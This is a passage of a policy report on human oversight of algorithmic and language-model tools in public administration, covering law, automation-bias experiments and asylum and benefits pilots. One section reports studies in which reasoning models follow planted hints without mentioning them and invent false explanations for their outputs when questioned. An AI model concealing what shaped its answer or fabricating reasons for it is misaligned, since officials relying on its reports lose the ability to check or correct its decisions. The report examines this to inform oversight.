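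The overseer need not be the official who signs the decision. An authority might appoint a small team to monitor the system's overall performance while caseworkers handle individual files. The Act would then ensure that someone understood the system, but leave the authority to pass on what the caseworkers needed.

The Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people, so the Act would probably not apply to an averaging formula like Robodebt's. Some AI systems for narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt from the high-risk duties, unless they profile people.

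Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions an official makes with the help of a recommendation, so it is broader than the right in the Dun & Bradstreet case. An official who has to explain the system's role needs to know what role it played. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

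The main duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until these duties apply, officials in the EU depend mainly on data protection law and national administrative law for the information they need.

### The rules compared

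| Rule | Whom it protects | What the official must be able to see | Does it reach recommendations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English duty to inquire | People affected by the decision | Enough to answer the legal question, and on Huq's view evidence that the system is suitable and reliable | Yes, but courts set a high threshold for a breach |
| UK equality duty (Bridges) | Groups protected from discrimination | Not specified, though the authority must investigate bias | Yes |
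| Dutch AERIUS ruling | People who challenge a decision | Not specified, though the authority must publish its choices, data and assumptions | Yes, if the decision is partly automated |
| Italian Council of State, 2019 | People affected by the decision | Enough to check, validate or refute the result | Yes in principle, though the cases concerned automated assignments |
| French administrative code | People affected, if they ask | Not specified, though the authority must be able to state data sources, parameters and weights | Yes, with exceptions that may cover fraud detection |
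| French Constitutional Council, 2018 | People affected by the decision | Not specified, though the authority must control changes to the algorithm | No |
| GDPR Article 22 and SCHUFA | People affected by the decision | All relevant data, if the official's involvement is to be meaningful | Only if the outcome depends mainly on the recommendation |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | People affected, if they ask | Not specified | Only where Article 22 applies |
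| EU passenger-records judgment | Air passengers | Objective criteria for checking the match and whether the process discriminates | Yes, for every match |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | People affected by the decision | Not specified | No, if human involvement is meaningful |
| Dutch guidance on human intervention | People affected by the decision | All relevant data, and an outline of how the tool selects cases | Yes |
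| EU AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | People affected by high-risk systems | The system's capacities and limitations, and how to interpret its output | Yes, from December 2027 for benefits and asylum |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People affected, if they ask | Not specified, though the authority must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes, for listed high-risk uses |

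## Do officials catch more errors when they see more?

The EU AI Act and the Dutch guidance on human intervention rest on the assumption that a well-informed official will notice when a recommendation is wrong. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption, but more often on students, bank staff and online volunteers than on officials.

The experiments differ in what people can see. In the invented fraud case, the software could show that the income mismatch added most to the score, which is an output explanation. It could show the model itself, with its three coefficients and its threshold. Or it could show the evidence behind the recommendation by linking the mismatch to the payslip with another person's name on it. A finding about one of these treatments may not hold for the others.

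The experiments also differ in what they measure. Many record whether people trust or follow advice, because measuring error detection requires cases in which researchers know the advice is wrong. Overall accuracy can rise even when officials catch fewer errors. Suppose software makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 90 are right. Without an explanation, officials accept 72 of the right ones and reject 5 of the wrong ones, so they decide 77 cases correctly. With an explanation, they accept 86 of the right ones and reject 2 of the wrong ones, so they decide 88 cases correctly but let through 8 wrong recommendations instead of 5.

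### Officials trust advice they already agree with

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three Dutch experiments, published as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others were told that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, which had 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

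The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result. Participants also followed a prediction of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants also followed the algorithm's advice no more than the expert's, but they showed no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect could wear off.

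Here, "no automation bias" means only that people did not trust the algorithm more than they trusted an expert. They may still have trusted both too much. The experiments also did not test whether people did better when they could see more.

*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested the effect of an explanation on 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three invented crime reports (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose one of two places to go to block the suspects' escape. Software recommended one of the places. The researchers knew from interviews with other officers which place police would normally expect to be right. After a cash-machine robbery, for instance, officers expect the suspects to drive off along the highway.

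The researchers randomly varied whether the software recommended the expected place and whether it gave a reason, such as that robbers often flee by the highway. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7:

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The software recommends the expected place | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| The software recommends the other place | 4.73 | 4.98 |

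Officers trusted the recommendation about 0.38 points more when it was the one they expected. The explanation increased trust by only about 0.13 points, which could easily be chance, though the sample may have been too small to detect a small effect. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

Neither place was the correct answer, so the study could not count errors. The explanations were also general statements that officers could accept or doubt but not check. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers can correct faulty advice when it conflicts with their professional knowledge, but will probably miss errors that match their own biases. That is a problem for validation, because software trained on officials' past decisions is likely to repeat their mistakes.

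Interviews also suggest that officials seldom follow software blindly. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow asked frontline officials how they used algorithmic tools. They most often combined the tool with their own judgement, less often ignored the tool, and rarely deferred to it. Interviews are a weak way to detect deference, though, since people may not notice it in themselves or want to admit it.

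Officials may also become less careful as they get used to a system, for example after approving 200 sound recommendations in a row. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long history of highly reliable automation, but the officers in their study saw a new system at most three times.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers a rare chance to see how staff respond to wrong recommendations in real cases. From August 2016 to December 2017, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gave some reports of child abuse or neglect the wrong score on its scale of 1 to 20. Staff use the score to help decide which reports to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its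 score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a process in which a caseworker gathered information about the family, assessed the risk and made a recommendation before running the tool. The tool displayed a single score for the whole report. A supervisor reviewed the report and the score and made the final decision.

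The caseworkers therefore had evidence and a view of their own before they saw the score. This probably helped them recognise a wrong score, although the tool gave no reasons for it. The study is the best field evidence that officials who know a case well can catch errors without an explanation of the output. But it had no comparison group that saw the score without the evidence, so it cannot show how much the evidence contributed.

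The fault also lasted for well over a year. Staff could sense that a score did not fit a family without realising that the software was miscalculating scores. To discover the fault, someone would have had to collect the cases where staff disagreed with the score and look for a common cause.

Cheng and colleagues compared what staff decided between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every report that scored 15 or more. They excluded reports that staff had no discretion over. The policy would have led to investigations for 71 per cent of the Black children and 51 per cent of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff chose to investigate for 61.8 per cent of the Black children and 52.8 per cent of the white children, a gap of 9 points. Before the county introduced the tool, the gap was 11.3 points.

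A smaller gap does not necessarily mean fewer errors, because risk may differ between groups. The tool was better than staff at predicting the outcomes it was trained to predict, such as whether a child would enter foster care within two years. But interviews with 13 caseworkers and supervisors suggested that staff had a different aim. The outcomes are also an imperfect test, since an investigation can change what happens to a child.

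Another weakness of the comparison is that Cheng and colleagues used the corrected scores throughout, so they sometimes counted staff as disagreeing with a score the staff never saw. This makes sense for estimating what a fully automated policy would have done, but it makes it harder to tell how staff responded to the scores they saw.

When the tool gave a child one of the highest scores, the county required an investigation unless a supervisor documented a reason for an exception. Supervisors made exceptions for 21 per cent of the children covered by this rule.

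Human judgement can also make disparities worse. Cheng and colleagues cite Albright's research on American bail hearings, in which judges saw a risk score and a recommendation. By departing from the recommendations, the judges produced a wider racial gap than the tool would have produced alone, and a wider gap than existed in judges' decisions before they had the tool. Overriding recommendations can therefore help or harm, depending on which ones people override.

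### Seeing the rules

*Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people make better decisions when they can see how a system reaches its recommendations. Participants received the relevant legislation and decided whether to grant or refuse 30 applications for asylum or residence in the Netherlands. They made some decisions without advice. For others, they saw a machine-learning model's recommendation and its level of certainty. For the rest, they saw a recommendation from a system of coded rules and could look at the rules and the input data. Half of the recommendations were wrong.

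The average number of correct decisions out of 30 was:

| | No advice | Opaque model | Visible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants without experience | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| Participants with experience | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

Participants who could see the rules made 4.2 mistakes on average, compared with 5.35 for those who had only the model's recommendation, a difference of just over one case out of 30. Experience mattered more, but even experienced participants missed some of the wrong recommendations.

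The participants were mostly master's students preparing for government work, with a few civil servants. The researchers counted all the international students as experienced, so "experience" partly meant having applied for a visa, which is quite different from having decided hundreds of cases.

The visible-rules condition also combined two treatments, because participants could see both the rules and the data. They might have done just as well with the data alone, so the study doesn't show whether an official should ask for the rule or the payslip.

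Oddly, participants did better with either kind of advice than with none, even though the recommendations were wrong half the time, which is no better than a coin toss in a yes-or-no choice. Presumably something that came with the recommendations helped them, such as the rules or the information about the model's certainty. The improvement is therefore not evidence that people benefit from recommendations this inaccurate.

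Participants had to decide immediately and could not make further enquiries, which some found frustrating. The researchers also left out contested cases, so that each case had one correct answer. The results are therefore more relevant to applying clear rules than to sensitive cases like Marta's, where the law allows either outcome.

A larger set of experiments produced a less encouraging result. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a simple linear model. Some could see the model and its coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

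People who could see how the simple two-fact model worked were better at predicting what it would do. But seeing inside a model did not make people follow it more closely when that would have helped them, and it made them worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, such as those the model made on apartments with an unusual combination of features. The researchers suspect that participants had too much information to take in. Rajiv's domain expert had a similar concern when asking that nothing more be added to the screen.

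The two experiments may be compatible. In the Dutch one, participants could check a rule against the legislation and the facts of the application. In the other, a coefficient for the number of bathrooms showed how the model reached a price but gave participants nothing independent to check the price against. An official who sees that a fraud model adds 1.2 for an income mismatch likewise has nothing to check it against until they open the payslip.

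### Seeing that a system discriminates

Marta's official might not have questioned the recommendation even if the software had disclosed that nationality counted against her. Some evidence for this comes from *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Its participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. None took part as officials, but their choice was similar to one an official might face.

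The researchers first asked 528 other people to do a five-minute arithmetic task and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well or repay. The "generic" model's inputs included gender and nationality, which the "fair" model left out. Each professional then made twelve choices between two people, deciding which one to hire or lend money to. About a third of the professionals worked without advice, a third had advice from the fair model and a third had advice from the generic one.

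The discrimination was easy to see. The screen showed how each characteristic affected a person's grade. In one example, the generic model gave a man two plus signs for his gender and a woman two minus signs. The researchers also warned users of this model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Even so, participants followed the generic model as often as the fair one.

The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. German and Italian participants tended to prefer candidates from their own country, and they could override the fair model to favor them. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

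However, participants had a financial reason to follow the generic model. The researchers paid them according to how well the people they chose had performed, and the generic models fitted the data better than the fair ones. In the banking task, the generic model's accuracy score was 91.7 per cent and the fair model's was 84.5 per cent. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation.

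An official has a legal duty to treat people equally and should not benefit from refusing the right claimants. Still, the study suggests that disclosing an unlawful factor may achieve little unless officials know what to do about it. Marta's official would need a list of factors that includes nationality and an instruction that nationality must not influence the cut-off.

The study could not measure the effect of the explanations, because every participant who received advice also received explanations. Without the plus and minus signs, participants might have followed the generic model even more often, or just as often.

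Explanations may be more useful for finding a bad model than for finding a bad recommendation. In 2016, the developers of LIME deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its results to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. Because these students had specialist knowledge and looked at several cases together, the result supports giving explanations to people who test a model more than to an official reviewing a single case.

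### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, offers a reason for these mixed results. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only if it lets someone verify the recommendation, and that most explanations do not. This, they argue, is why people who receive advice and explanations so rarely do better than both an unaided person and the software alone.

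When software solves a maze, the route it draws is a useful explanation because anyone can check it by following the line, which is quicker than solving the maze. A list of factors seldom makes a recommendation easier to check. Someone who learns that an applicant's age and income lowered a score still cannot tell whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

The thesis is based on earlier experiments rather than a new one, but it fits much of the evidence. The police officers could not verify that these particular robbers would take the highway, and the officers' trust hardly changed. The participants who saw the rules could compare them with the legislation and the case, and did somewhat better. In Allegheny County, staff could compare a score with what they had learned about the family, although no one could yet verify the tool's prediction about the next two years.

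An explanation that people cannot check may still persuade them. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether or not these were correct. Selten and colleagues mention another 2021 study in which explanations persuaded people to follow wrong advice. The same pattern appears in the example of 100 recommendations, where accuracy rose while officials caught fewer errors.

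The thesis supports giving officials a link to the payslip rather than a more detailed breakdown of the score. It is less useful for forecasts such as OxRec's, where an officer can check the inputs but has to rely on testing to judge the prediction itself.

Marta's case shows the limit of verification, since every sentence in the text attached to her refusal was true and easy to check. Officials must be able to check a recommendation, but they also need some way to find out what it leaves out.

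*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on people and software working together. It is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This second difference averaged 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

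People working with an AI tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This is possibly because people who are good at a task can also judge when to accept advice about it. The worse results were mostly in tasks where people had to choose between options, as officials do. Explanations from the AI made no clear difference to the results.

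The 106 experiments covered many fields, few of them like casework, and the systems they used are now several years old. More accurate software does not remove the difficulty, since people in these experiments added least where the AI was already better than they were. Unlike most participants, however, an official can telephone an employer or ask a claimant for a document, and so obtain facts that the software does not have.

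The evidence for the three treatments is therefore uneven:

| What the official sees | Example from the fraud case | Evidence from officials | Evidence from other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation of the output | The income mismatch added most to the score | No clear effect on police officers' trust (Selten and colleagues), with errors not measured | No clear benefit on average in Vaccaro's meta-analysis |
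| The model or its rules | The three coefficients and the threshold | A few civil servants took part in the experiment by Janssen and colleagues, too few to analyse separately | Slightly fewer mistakes with visible rules and data, but worse detection of large mistakes with visible coefficients |
| The evidence behind the recommendation | The payslip with another person's name | Allegheny staff who knew the case often resisted wrong scores, but there was no comparison group | Fok and Weld's argument that people need something they can verify |

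The experiment most relevant to process transparency would give two groups of officials the same recommendation, show only one group the trail back to its sources, and count the errors each group catches. None of these studies did this. In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call for research that takes seriously the biases in how people use algorithms in government, where organisations and institutions add further difficulties.

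### Green's case against human oversight policies

If officials often miss errors, a law that relies on them to correct software may protect people less than it seems to. Ben Green argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), based on 41 policies that require or encourage such oversight. He claims these policies have two flaws.

People cannot reliably check algorithmic recommendations in the way policies require. They accept wrong recommendations, reject right ones and sometimes add their own biases. Neither giving people explanations nor telling them they are free to disagree has solved this.

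The second is that a promise of human oversight makes flawed software look acceptable. An authority can answer doubts about a system by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, even if it has no evidence that the official catches the system's errors. When something goes wrong, it can blame the official instead of the people who chose the software. DWP, the Home Office and South Wales Police have all cited a human decision or check in support of their systems.

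Green proposes shifting the burden to the institution. Before an authority uses an algorithm, it should justify why the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. A democratic body should then review this justification and decide whether to approve it. Without this evidence, adding an official at the end of the process would not be enough.

Staff in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores in real cases, so Green's first claim is too strong if it means that officials cannot catch errors at all. But these staff had professional experience, investigated before they saw the score, and could override it. A policy that requires only "human review" guarantees none of these conditions. The county's experience therefore counts against Green's claim where oversight is well designed, but much of Green's criticism of the policies still holds.

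Another reply is that human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU AI Act, connects oversight with several senses of fairness, including accountability, empathy and non-discrimination. A claimant can tell an official that the family never boarded the plane because their child had a seizure, and the official can answer for the decision. These are good reasons to keep an official involved, but the claimant gains little if the official listens sympathetically and then trusts the false travel record.

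Tschiatschek and colleagues also point out that the people who choose a system and the officials who use it may want different things. In their example, the leaders of an employment service adopt software to reduce unemployment, perhaps especially among some groups. Officials see individual jobseekers and may not know about these wider aims. If officials depart from enough recommendations, they can defeat the aims even if no single decision looks wrong.

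Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest that the leaders could choose the algorithm that would still do best if officials used their discretion in the least helpful way:

$$\mathcal{A}^* = \arg\max_{\mathcal{A}} \; \min_{\pi \in \Pi(\mathcal{A})} F(\pi)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is an algorithm, $\Pi(\mathcal{A})$ contains every pattern of decisions officials could produce with it, and F measures how well a pattern achieves the leaders' aims. The minimum is the worst result officials could produce with a given algorithm, and the leaders pick the algorithm whose worst result is best. In a test on a standard machine-learning dataset, the researchers found that officials could have a significant effect even if they could change only a limited number of recommendations.

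The test used no real officials, and its worst case is a pessimistic estimate of how they behave. The test also counts a departure from the leaders' aims as a loss, even when the law requires an official to depart from an unlawful policy. The researchers' practical advice is more useful than the formula. They recommend that authorities define the official's role clearly and provide the information it requires, including what the system is meant to achieve.

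This advice is compatible with Green's proposal, because an authority that has defined the official's role can test whether officials can perform it. It could plant files with known errors, such as a misfiled payslip or an unused airline booking, among ordinary work and stop any resulting decision before it took effect. Some officials would receive a list of factors and others a link to the source of each figure. The authority could then compare how many planted errors each group caught and how many sound recommendations each wrongly rejected.

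## What changes when the recommendation comes from a language model?

Most participants in those experiments received a score, a recommended option or a short list of factors. A language model gives an official whole paragraphs about documents that the official often hasn't opened yet. The text can influence how the official sees the facts, the rules and the reasons for a decision, even if it never proposes an outcome.

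Authorities use language models at several points in a case. The Home Office has one asylum tool that summarises interviews and another that searches the department's country reports. Both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing that calls for their suspension. In the United States, the non-profit Code for America and the AI company Anthropic are developing a tool that answers caseworkers' questions about food benefits (GovExec, 2026). Colorado has tried a model that drafts questions for people who claim unemployment benefit. About a dozen staff at a county commission in Riverside, California, are piloting an agent that fills in benefit applications (Route Fifty, *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers' service delivery*, 2026).

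None of these tools is meant to decide a claim. But an official who relies on a summary, a policy answer or a completed form still has output to check, and each can contain different kinds of errors.

### Facts that a summary leaves out

Suppose an asylum applicant says on page 9 of his interview transcript that police detained him in March, and on page 41 that soldiers detained him in June. The language model's summary mentions only the March detention. Everything in it is true, so an official who checks it against page 9 will find no mistake. The official then reads a doctor's letter about injuries from June, knows of nothing that would explain them, and begins to doubt the applicant.

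The official could have looked up the month if the summary had given the wrong one, but has to read page 41 to discover that June is missing. The summary was supposed to reduce that kind of reading.

The best evidence on how often a language model's summaries are faulty comes from the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), which covers small pilots between May and December 2024. The model summarised interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Technical specialists reviewed every summary before officials could use it, and removed 9 per cent for being inaccurate or incomplete. Officials handled those cases in the usual way.

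The pilot therefore tested the summaries that had passed a specialist's check. In April 2026 an MP asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from officials. The minister, Alex Norris, replied the day after the tool became operational (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). He said that officials must read all the evidence before they decide, and that regular quality checks cover whether they considered every document. He did not mention anyone checking each summary first. If nobody does and the pilot's error rate holds, about nine in every 100 summaries that reach officials are ones the pilot's specialists would have removed.

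The requirement to read everything would solve the problem if officials always complied, but the time the tool saves casts doubt on whether they do. Officials with a summary spent 23 minutes (32 per cent) less on the transcript than the comparison group, which implies about 49 minutes with a summary and 72 without. They may have read the whole transcript faster because they already knew the story, or they may have read less of it. The Home Office relied on officials' own records of their cases, which do not show which of these happened.

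The designers left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot technically simple. Some officials said the summaries saved them little time because of this. Of the 26 officials who answered the survey, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it contained the right amount of information.

The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion met its standard with and without the tool. It doesn't give the sample size, so the check could have missed a modest effect on quality. None of the officials interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decision, but an official who never learned of the June detention would have said the same.

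Alsherif and Deen say that officials do not have to verify the output against the original material. This is compatible with the minister's answer, since an official can read all the evidence without comparing it with the summary. They also report that the Home Office refused to give the public the prompt, which contains the instructions for what the model should include. Officials need to know at least what the model is instructed to include. If it is instructed to include only events that involve the police, it will leave out the soldiers in June every time it is run.

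The authority also cannot count on its ordinary quality checks to catch what officials miss. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports that an official inspection of asylum casework from June to December 2025 found that decision quality had fallen to an "unacceptable level" while the backlog shrank. The policy search tool was in full use for most of that period, although the timing alone does not show that it contributed. The Home Office says it evaluates both tools regularly and plans to publish updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says UK Home Office secretly uses AI*.

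### Wrong answers about the rules

Officials usually ask a model about policy because they don't know the answer, so they may not recognise a wrong one. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested this on 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food benefit.

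A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers controlled how many suggestions were right, so they knew exactly when the advice was wrong:

| Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 76.3% |

Even a mediocre chatbot raised caseworkers' average accuracy, but its wrong suggestions led them to miss questions they could have answered correctly by themselves. On easy questions, where at least three-quarters of the control group's answers were right, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

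They also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, practically zero. They reported following about 70 per cent of the suggestions, and this share did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. They rejected good advice too. When every suggestion was right, they still answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly.

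These caseworkers had to answer without looking anything up, and 37 per cent failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions closely. An official with the policy manual open might do better. Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing caseworkers verbatim quotations from the policy so they can verify an answer, but have not yet reported whether this improves accuracy.

The experiment grew out of a real chatbot built by Nava, a company that develops public services. Nava says its chatbot retrieves information from vetted sources, cites them and has guardrails that prevent hallucinations, or made-up statements. Gosciak and colleagues found that it answered 85 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. They also asked 89 of the questions in open-ended form, as a caseworker normally would, and it answered 76 per cent of those correctly. Use of the chatbot tended to decline during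 a 14-week pilot, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

A chatbot that uses vetted sources can still give a wrong answer because its search can miss relevant passages. The software searches the policy documents for passages that resemble the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model generates an answer from them. Under the California rules, an older person who receives certain benefits can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from their income, but a younger adult who isn't legally disabled cannot. If the search finds the sentence about travel costs but misses the condition about age and disability, the official may get an answer saying that a healthy 35-year-old can claim the deduction. The official could click on the quotation and find those exact words in the policy document.

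### Drafting questions instead of answers

Colorado gave its model a task that leaves more of the judgement with the official. When someone claims unemployment benefit after leaving a job, the official often has to ask the claimant or former employer for more details. The model suggested topics, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift, and the official chose some or added others. The model then drafted questions that the official could edit or delete.

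Draft questions from a language model are easier to validate than a summary. The official has the claim and the employer's response on the same screen, and can judge a question by reading it. The answers also add evidence to the file. A draft can still omit an important question, but the official has read the material that would suggest it.

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested the tool with eight of the state's officials on real past claims. Each official worked with the model in some weeks and without it in others, and together they produced 788 drafts. Senior managers and members of the department's quality assurance team then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

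All eight officials found the tool useful, but it saved them an average of only four seconds per draft, and the reviewers showed no clear preference for the drafts written with its help. Neither result was statistically significant. In complicated cases, the officials spent the time they saved editing the model's text.

In 54 per cent of comparisons, the reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to those that officials had originally sent, and in 31 per cent they preferred the originals. But they also preferred the questions that officials wrote without the model during the trial to the originals, by 56 per cent to 26. These officials may have been more experienced than average, had more time, or taken more care because researchers were watching. An authority that compared its new tool only with past files would have credited the tool with an improvement that its staff could achieve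 without it.

The tool may help some officials more than others. Two said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and the reviewers strongly preferred the drafts those two wrote with the model. The model was small by current standards because the department wanted one that could run on computers it controlled. A stronger model might save more time, though the official would still have to read and edit its output.

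### A model's account of its own reasoning

Officials may hope to check a language model's output by reading how the model reached it. Many recent models, known as reasoning models, write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. These steps would be very useful to officials if they reliably recorded what produced the answer.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested this with 12 reasoning models whose developers let anyone download them. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and the prompts contained hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a professor, for example, and another offered it as leaked information. Young then selected the 10,506 responses in which the model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested, and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words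 related to the hint:

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answer would have found no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. Access to the reasoning would have helped a lot, but in about one case in eight, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint.

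One type of hint resembles an earlier decision, which officials often find in a file. When the prompt suggested that the model had already given the wrong answer, 72.2 per cent of the affected responses mentioned this only in the reasoning. A model that drafts a new decision on a benefit claim might likewise follow a previous refusal, then justify the result entirely from the claimant's income. The official would receive a text like the one attached to Marta's refusal, with no mention that the earlier refusal had determined the result.

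The figures are approximate. A search for words such as "source" or "pattern" can find them in unrelated contexts and can miss a hint that the model paraphrased. Some models might also have chosen the same wrong answer without any hint. In a companion paper, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), other language models judged whether each response acknowledged the hint, and the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across the models tested. An authority therefore cannot assume that a result for one model applies to another.

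*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. In one of its examples, the hint leads the model to skip options it would otherwise have considered, but the text may still accurately show the steps the model took. This is a fair point about what faithfulness means, but an accurate record of the steps behind Marta's refusal would still be inadequate for an official if it left out that her nationality had led the model to take them.

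Asking the model afterwards doesn't solve the problem either. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a reason into the reasoning text of three models. In one task, the models had to list the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and the inserted text told them to leave out Einstein. Some of the reasons were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, while others were extreme, such as hatred of humans.

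The models included the expected name more than 99 per cent of the time without the inserted text, and adding the text lowered that rate by 56 to 93 percentage points. The researchers then asked each model why it had left the name out. When the real reason was extreme, the models gave it in less than 10 per cent of cases overall. When it was plausible, they gave it in 14 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In the other replies, the models often invented an explanation, such as wanting to cover a variety of scientific fields.

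This test was deliberately artificial, and real benefits files would not have hatred of humans inserted into them. It still shows that an official who asks the model "Why did you recommend refusal?" receives more generated text, which needs as much checking as the recommendation did.

In many offices the official would not see the model's reasoning. Hao and colleagues had to exclude commercial closed models because their developers do not release the full reasoning text. The Home Office uses GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model and answers without writing a reasoning text first.

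### The same question, a different answer

A language model writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece partly at random from the likely options. Unless the operator reduces this randomness, the same file and prompt can produce different summaries, and sometimes different conclusions.

Hao and colleagues ran every question 100 times, which gives an idea of the range. When nothing was inserted, the models were very consistent about Einstein. Their explanations were less consistent. The largest Qwen model gave the plausible inserted reason in 16 of 100 replies to one question and in 99 of 100 replies to another.

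*Thought Branches* (2025) argues that researchers should run a model many times to interpret its reasoning. A hint can shift how often each answer appears even if no single piece of reasoning mentions it. If a model recommends refusing a hardship grant in 14 of 20 runs and paying it in the other six, an official who sees only one of the 14 refusals gets a confident recommendation. If the official knew about all 20 runs, they would realise that the case was close and look harder at the rule and the evidence. Twenty identical answers would not prove that the model was right, however, since it can repeat the same mistake every time.

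The Home Office's evaluation does not report whether the model produced the same summary when run repeatedly on the same transcript. If its summaries vary, two officials with the same transcript could start with different accounts of the applicant's life.

Errors can accumulate when the language model works as an agent, because each step builds on the one before. If an agent takes ten steps to fill in an application, and each has an independent 98 per cent chance of being right, the whole form will be right only about 82 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰). The finished form does not show whether a wrong address came from an old record, a misread letter or a guess, so the civil servant checking it needs to see where each entry came from.

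### What an official can check instead

An authority cannot make a language model explain itself reliably, but it can make the output easier to compare with the file:

| Record or check | What it can reveal | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| A link from each statement to a passage in the file | Invented or distorted facts | Facts that the summary leaves out, and false statements in the source itself |
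| A log of the passages the software retrieved | An exception or condition that the search did not find | A passage that the model received but misread |
| A fixed model version and saved settings | Whether an update changed the results | Errors that were there from the start |
| The stored prompt | Instructions that exclude certain facts or favour an outcome | Influences the model learned in training |
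| A comparison with the full file, on a sample of cases | Omissions, and how often they happen | Omissions in the files outside the sample |

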